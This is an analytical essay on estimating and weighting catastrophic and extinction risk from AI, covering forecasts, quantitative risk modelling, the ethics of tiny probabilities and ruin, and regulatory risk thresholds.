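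A more serious difficulty is that nobody knows what value to use for P(X|not A). Ord and colleagues acknowledge this, and their 1 in 1,000 is an illustration. The formula can show that one in a billion is not credible, but it cannot supply the right number. Additional arguments help if they are independent, because the catastrophe then requires all of them to fail. The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider used three arguments. First, any black holes it produced should evaporate. Second, any that did not evaporate should keep their electric charge, so the Earth would have trapped the ones that cosmic rays make, and its survival suggests that they are harmless. Third, even if stable black holes could lose their charge, they would either consume the Earth too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers still observe.

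Safety arguments about AI rest on much less settled science. Suppose a developer concludes that a model has a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, but there is a 10% chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the risk is 1%. The overall probability is then about 0.1%, a hundred times the developer's figure. Both figures would rate a 1 on Staffordshire's likelihood scale.

### Forecasts of extinction from AI

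Analysts call a situation deeply uncertain when the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024) that extinction from AI is deeply uncertain in this sense, and that governments should disregard estimates of its probability.

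An estimate of the probability of AI extinction could rest on past frequencies, theory or personal judgement. Insurers can count past car crashes, but AI extinction has no suitable class of past events. Astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact from well-tested physics, but there is no comparable theory of AI. That leaves personal judgement, and a forecaster's good record on ordinary questions is weak evidence of skill with rare events. Forecasters are often graded by Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. A forecaster who gives a 1% chance to one-in-a-million events overstates the risk ten-thousandfold but still scores about 0.0001 per question, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% every time.

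The forecasts also disagree widely. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) describes a 2022 tournament in which the median estimate for AI causing human extinction by 2100 was 0.38% among skilled generalist forecasters and 3% among AI experts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, whose median estimate for extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Both exercises predate most of the recent progress in AI. If Staffordshire's bands applied to the whole period instead of one year, 0.38% would rate a 2, 3% a 3 and 10% a 4. With an impact rating of 5, the score would be 10, 15 or 20, and the colour orange or red, depending on which estimate the assessor used.

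*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) offers an answer to this kind of scepticism, though it came out a year earlier. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger had no large statistical trials either. Risk managers often work with imprecise and contested probabilities from expert judgement, and they have no alternative when doing nothing is one of the options.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend choosing policies that make sense across a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. This works for cheap measures such as better cybersecurity. But some precautions, such as a long delay to a useful model, are justified only if the risk is substantial. Governments that reject every such precaution are in effect treating the risk as small, which is also a judgement about probability. Narayanan and Kapoor make a strong case against relying on any single figure,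 but their case against using a range is weaker.

### Quantified scenarios

SaferAI, a French non-profit, has tried a method close to the simulations that Krisper would use instead of a matrix. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, divide the work into six steps:

1. Choose representative scenarios, each with a type of attacker, target and method.
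2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does.
3. Estimate these quantities for attackers without AI.
4. Choose indicators of what an AI system can do, such as benchmark tasks.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had an AI able to complete tasks of a given difficulty.
6. Draw values from the experts' ranges many times, to produce a distribution of yearly damage.

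*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025), a companion study, modelled nine cyberattack scenarios, from amateur phishing to espionage by elite state hackers. The best AI of late 2025 raised expected yearly losses in seven of them. Expected losses fell in the other two, the espionage scenario and ransomware against large companies, partly because the estimators gave narrower ranges than the baseline had.

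Nine human experts made estimates for one scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses. For the other scenarios, Murray and colleagues prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five cybersecurity experts. On the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The two groups' estimates of how much AI multiplied the total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but argue that publishing them lets experts see where they disagree.

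The human experts' results also looked fat-tailed. Their average total risk was above the 75th percentile of the simulated values, and the tail grew heavier as the hypothetical AI became more capable. But this reflects the experts' uncertainty, not measurements of actual losses.

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates fat-tailed risks, because the experts' ranges describe uncertainty about the average loss and not the full spread of losses. They recommend modelling the tail separately. They also fit distributions with fixed upper limits and set the probability of harm by any route outside the model to zero, which leaves out much of the second half of the formula in *Probing the Improbable*. This may be tolerable for ransomware, where thousands of attacks have already occurred, but the missing routes could make up most of the risk from loss of control over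 AI.

Wisakanto and colleagues' 2025 framework adapts probabilistic risk assessment, which nuclear engineers developed to calculate how combinations of component failures could cause an accident. The traditional method assumes that engineers can list the ways a system might fail. Jackson, Raman and colleagues explain in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) that assessors widen the search for AI by working through a system's capabilities, knowledge and access to tools, and by tracing routes forwards to possible harms and backwards from them. For each route, they multiply the probabilities that a capability exists, that somebody misuses it if it does, and that harm follows. They place the result on a ten-level matrix whose bands span orders of magnitude. Such wide bands bring back some range compression, but the assessors have to write down the assumptions behind each cell.

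*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) addresses catastrophes that nobody has thought of. It divides events into observed, imagined but not observed, and still unknown. To move events out of the unknown category, one team writes detailed disaster stories and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimates the probability and cost of each. The American terrorism insurance programme already does something similar. It has asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta.

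In their mathematical model, an analyst who skips this exercise underestimates the yearly loss by (1 − π)λξ, where λ is the frequency of the imagined catastrophes, ξ their average loss and π the share of that risk the analyst notices anyway. If such events came once a century and killed 2 million people on average, an analyst who noticed a quarter of the risk would miss 15,000 expected deaths a year. The result depends on the underwriters' estimates being right on average, which nobody can check before a catastrophe. It also requires a finite average loss, which the cap on deaths guarantees, but a fat tail would still make ξ very hard to estimate. Carpenter and colleagues add that people who have imagined many disasters may become overconfident about the ones they have missed.

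Jackson and colleagues report on a workshop where 22 experts suggested that many current methods may give only a lower bound on risk, because no model includes everything. A lower bound can show that a risk is unacceptable, but not that it is acceptable. Nobody can validate these models against catastrophes that have not happened, either. Jackson and colleagues therefore favour building several models with different assumptions. Two models might disagree about yearly damage but rank safeguards in the same order, which would be enough to decide which one to fund first.

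In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) recommend deciding whether a system is safe enough by combining probabilities with firm guarantees against the worst outcomes. They found this combination in all five industries they reviewed, including nuclear power and aviation. They concede that AI developers cannot yet offer strong guarantees, because even the developers do not fully understand the inner workings of the systems they train.

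## How much should a small chance of human extinction count?

Even if assessors agreed on the probability that AI will cause human extinction, they would still have to decide how much weight to give the loss. The illustrative heat map puts every toll above 10,000 deaths in one band. Expected loss does better, because it treats 8 billion deaths as 8,000 times worse than a million. Some philosophers argue that even this ratio is far too low, since extinction also prevents everything that would have come later. Taleb and several co-authors go further, arguing that nobody should multiply such a loss by its probability.

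### The loss of the future

In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) counts extinction, a permanent collapse of civilisation and an inescapable dystopia as existential catastrophes. The Earth should remain habitable for hundreds of millions of years, long enough for millions of generations. A disaster that killed 4 billion people would cause half as many deaths as extinction, but on Ord's view it would be much less than half as bad, because the survivors could rebuild and have descendants.

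Ord adds that humanity cannot learn to manage such risks by trial and error. Airlines become safer partly by investigating crashes, but an existential catastrophe allows no second attempt. The closest substitute is to study near misses, such as one aboard a Soviet submarine near Cuba in 1962. The captain wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, and the only officer who refused consent was the flotilla's commander, who happened to be on board.

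Institutions that have dealt only with recoverable losses are poorly prepared for extinction risks, and Ord calls for new ones that would never fail. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, he said that the World Health Organization and the American Centers for Disease Control had disappointed him during the Covid pandemic. He had heard a hypothesis that their skills had withered over decades without a major crisis. An institution that guards against extinction might have to stay competent for far longer without practice.

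*The Precipice* gives Ord's best guesses for the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next 100 years: 1 in 1,000 each for climate change and nuclear war, 1 in 30 for pandemics, and 1 in 10 for unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human values. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes his warning that only the order of magnitude of these numbers is right. In the 2024 talk he gave no new figures and said that none had moved very far. He called the picture for AI mixed because language models had absorbed a great deal about human values and were not inherently agents, and governments had begun to pay attention, but the largest technology companies were now racing each other. He expected people to build agents out of language models, which they have since done.

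A heat map can make a 1-in-10 chance of extinction look small when it isn't. Spread evenly over a century, the chance is about 0.1% a year, which the illustrative grid colours yellow even for extinction. The expected loss over the century is 800 million deaths, not counting future generations.

Thorstad's *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that an existential catastrophe would mean the loss of more than 10^16 lives, even if humanity would otherwise never have settled space. Cutting the risk by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10^−8, would then save an expected 10^16 × 10^−8 = 100 million lives. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* quotes Bostrom's rule of thumb, "maxipok", that anyone acting for the impartial good should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe.

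### Ruin

Ruin is a loss from which there is no recovery. A gambler who has lost everything cannot win it back, because he has nothing left to bet. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue that the ruin of humanity or the biosphere needs to be treated differently from other losses.

Taleb and colleagues start from the fact that small risks accumulate. If an activity has a probability p of causing ruin each year, the chance of ruin within n years is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At 0.1% a year, that is 9.5% over a century and 63% over a thousand years, and it approaches certainty as n grows. Each exposure looks acceptable by itself, and whoever accepts one has the same reason to accept the next. They conclude that people must treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if the ruin were inevitable.

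They also argue that the loss is infinite. They measure harm by adding up the destruction over the whole time it lasts, so harm that lasts forever has no limit. Multiplying an infinite harm by any probability above zero gives an infinite expected loss, which no finite benefit can outweigh.

From this, Taleb and colleagues derive a version of the precautionary principle: if an action may cause irreversible harm worldwide, its proponents must show with near-certainty that it is safe. For local harms, they still consider ordinary risk management appropriate. They would severely limit genetically modified organisms, which they think could do global harm. They consider the harm from nuclear energy more limited and better understood.

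Collman, Rogero and Brewer make a related argument about AI in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They point out that a collapsing bridge cannot kill a billion people, whereas developers of the most advanced AI do not know the upper limit of the harm they might cause. They still want developers to estimate the total risk and stop if it exceeds the expected benefits, while Taleb and colleagues reject that kind of weighing where ruin is possible.

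Ord's argument is compatible with multiplying likelihood by impact, provided that the impact includes the lost future, but the ruin argument is not. Suppose a new technology would save 100,000 lives but has a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction. If we count only people alive today, the expected loss is 8,000 lives, so the technology looks worthwhile. If we count Bostrom's 10^16 lives, the expected loss is 10 billion, so it no longer does. If engineers then cut the chance to one in a trillion, the expected loss falls to 10,000 lives, and someone who accepts Bostrom's figure should approve. But if extinction is an infinite loss, the expected loss is still infinite at the lower probability, so Taleb and colleagues would refuse unless they judged that probability to be practically zero.

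The accumulation argument holds only if the risk persists. If a yearly risk of 0.1% shrinks by 5% each year, the total chance of ruin never exceeds 2%. Ord's long-term goal is "existential security", a world where humanity has reduced existential risk and keeps it low. Accumulation is a strong reason to want such a world, but a weaker reason to refuse a one-time risk.

Treating extinction as an infinite loss is harder to defend. Extinction is permanent, but the future it destroys may be finite. Even Ord's hopes for settling other worlds extend to trillions of years, not forever. Infinite losses also make it impossible to compare dangerous options. A plan with a 1% chance of extinction and a plan with a 0.01% chance both have an infinite expected loss, though almost anyone would prefer the second. Choosing whichever option has the lowest chance of extinction would avoid this problem, but it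 would imply that a government should let a billion people die to lower that chance from 1% to 0.9999999%.

Refusing a technology may carry a chance of ruin too. Suppose an AI system could halve the 1-in-30 risk that Ord assigns to pandemics while adding a 1-in-1,000 risk of its own. Using it would make humanity safer overall, but a rule against any action that might cause ruin would forbid it. Taleb and colleagues treat natural risks as practically zero because the Earth has survived them for 3 billion years. That reasoning has the same gap that Tegmark and Bostrom found in the collider analysis, and it doesn't cover engineered pandemics.

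Their rule about the burden of proof doesn't depend on the possible loss being infinite, because it is reasonable to demand evidence of safety from anyone who wants to expose the whole world to a risk.

### Tiny probabilities

Bostrom's approach avoids infinite values but gives very small probabilities a lot of influence. With 10^16 lives at stake, a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of preventing extinction is worth ten lives, so on this approach a donor should prefer it to saving nine people for certain. Philosophers call the extreme case Pascal's mugging. An unarmed mugger promises an astronomical reward in exchange for the victim's wallet. A victim who maximises expected value hands over the wallet, because the mugger can always promise enough to outweigh the victim's doubts.

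Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show how hard it is to avoid such conclusions. In their story, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999^2, and so on. Each swap looks like a bargain because it multiplies the prize by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1%. After 50,000 swaps, the chance of getting anything is below 1 in 10^21, and the person dies that night. As in the ruin argument, accepting a series of risks that each look attractive leads almost certainly to total loss.

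Every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has an unpleasant implication. A "reckless" theory implies that any sure benefit is worth trading for a tiny chance of a large enough one. Maximising expected value is reckless if value has no upper limit. A "timid" theory implies that a very slightly lower chance of winning a prize is sometimes not worth accepting, however much larger the prize becomes. The only alternative to both is to deny that if A is better than B, and B better than C, then A is better than C.

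Some timid theories put an upper limit on value. The importance of saving humanity could then depend on how much good already exists in distant galaxies, which seems irrelevant. Others ignore outcomes below some probability, but then the answer depends on how finely someone divides the outcomes. A risk manager could split a 1% chance of extinction into 10,000 scenarios, each with a one-in-a-million chance, and ignore them all. Beckstead and Thomas describe a version that avoids this by discounting only the extreme ends of the whole distribution. But near its cut-off, a tiny change in probability can outweigh any difference in the stakes.

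The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel replies in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024) that it isn't irrational to set decision theory aside when it leads to paradox. That is sensible for the devil's tickets, but it doesn't tell a regulator when to set the theory aside. Kokotajlo argues in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities* (2018) that views that undermine the case for reducing extinction risk also tend to undermine the case for wearing a seatbelt, voting or building safer nuclear reactors. He still thinks it naive to put preventing extinction above everything else when the chance of success is one in a quadrillion.

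The objection to relying on tiny probabilities has little force against AI risk as a whole. Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 isn't tiny, and neither is the 2022 forecasting tournament's 0.38%, which amounts to 30 million expected deaths among people alive today. The probabilities become tiny when someone evaluates a single precaution. If an extra month of testing lowered the chance of extinction by one in a billion, it would save eight expected lives among people alive today, or 10 million if future lives are counted using Bostrom's estimate. Whether the extra month is worthwhile could then depend almost entirely on the estimated number of future lives.

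### The size of the future

Thorstad, a philosopher, argues that estimates such as Bostrom's inflate the value of reducing existential risk. The first mistake he discusses is assuming a reduction in cumulative risk, the chance of a catastrophe at any time over a very long future. Most precautions reduce the risk for a limited period, and later generations will face risks of their own.

The value of reducing extinction risk this century depends heavily on the risk in later centuries. Suppose that 10 billion people live in each century and the risk of extinction is always 10% per century. If humanity survives this century, it can expect to last ten centuries on average, counting this one, for a total of 100 billion lives. Cutting this century's risk by a millionth of a percentage point is then worth 1,000 lives, compared with Bostrom's 100 million. If the risk instead drops to one in a million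 per century after this one, the average becomes a million centuries, or 10^16 lives, and the same cut is worth 100 million lives, matching Bostrom's figure.

In this model, the more dangerous later centuries are, the less humanity gains by surviving the present one. Ord expects the danger to pass, because he thinks humanity will either bring the risks under control within a few centuries or lose its future. Anyone who relies on Bostrom's figure needs an argument that the danger will pass, and a high estimate of today's AI risk doesn't provide one. Larger reductions in risk are valuable even if the danger persists. If every century carries a 10% risk, cutting this century's by one percentage point is still worth a billion lives.

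### Risk thresholds

Regulators in other industries can set risk limits without putting a value on the distant future. A risk threshold is a stated limit on how probable a harm of a given size may be before an activity must stop or change. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, cite American aviation, which limits the probability of failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. Many industries use two limits. Risk above the upper limit is unacceptable, and if the risk falls between the two, the operator must keep reducing it until the cost of further reduction is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

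Some thresholds tighten faster than the harm grows. In the Dutch nuclear industry, the limit for an accident that kills 10 × N people is a yearly probability of 10^−5 / N²:

| Deaths | Highest permitted yearly probability | Expected deaths a year at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 1 in 10 million | 0.00001 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 0.000001 |

The limit becomes a hundred times stricter when the number of deaths is ten times larger. If the regulator cared only about expected loss, the last column would be the same in every row. For 8 billion deaths, the formula would give a limit of about 1.6 × 10^−23 a year. No developer could show that a model met this limit, because the chance of a flaw in the safety argument would be far greater.

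Huw Price suggests a less extreme figure in *Big Bang, Low Bar*. He argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He estimates that commercial aviation has about one serious accident per 10 million flights, and takes this rate as a "very crude upper bound" on an acceptable risk of extinction from AI. In a population of 8 billion, a risk of one in 10 million equals 800 expected deaths.

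Price doesn't specify whether the limit is for each model, each company or each year. If developers released 100 models a year and each just met the limit, the total risk over a century would be about 1 in 1,000. American launch regulators settled a similar question. They once allowed a risk of 30 in a million for each of three hazards, such as explosive debris, and now allow 100 in a million for all three together.

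Koessler and colleagues recommend that AI companies define risk thresholds and use them to help set capability thresholds. A company would decide how much risk is acceptable, work out which capabilities would push the risk above that level without further safeguards, and then test its models for those capabilities. Stating the limit in expected deaths would let a company apply the same standard to the risks from cyberattacks and biological weapons. Setting it in advance would also make it harder to declare an inconvenient estimate acceptable afterwards. They argue that regulators should ideally choose the limits, because the public bears much of the harm.

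Risk thresholds rely on the same doubtful probabilities as heat maps. Koessler and colleagues concede this and add that a limit gives companies an incentive to produce low estimates. For now, they would let thresholds inform decisions but not determine them. A strict target also doesn't make an estimate reliable. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1-in-100,000 risk of catastrophic failure on the space shuttle, while the engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put it at about 1 in 100 launches. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) warn that estimates for novel catastrophes may span a very broad range, with no clear cutoff, and recommend leaving a margin of safety.

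Even a wide range of forecasts can show that a risk is too high. The forecasts of extinction or permanent disempowerment from AI in the previous section had medians from 0.38% to 10%, and even the lowest is 38,000 times Price's limit of 1 in 10 million. A regulator who applied that limit to AI as a whole wouldn't need to know which forecast was right. The comparison is less clear for a single model, since the forecasts cover many models over a long period. Proving that a model is safe enough is even harder, because a developer would have to defend a probability below the limit. A limit that strict might amount to a ban on advanced models, while one that developers could easily meet might allow far more risk than other industries accept.

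At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable, and 27 countries and the EU said they would define such thresholds too. The companies could base their thresholds on capabilities instead of probabilities. Collman and colleagues reviewed five developers' frameworks, the latest from March 2025, and found that none stated an acceptable level of remaining risk. Of the five frameworks that the Future of Life Institute graded in July 2025, only xAI's got any credit for a numerical limit. The EU's code lets companies set their own limits, and in September 2026 Anthropic still gave its overall risk rating in words.
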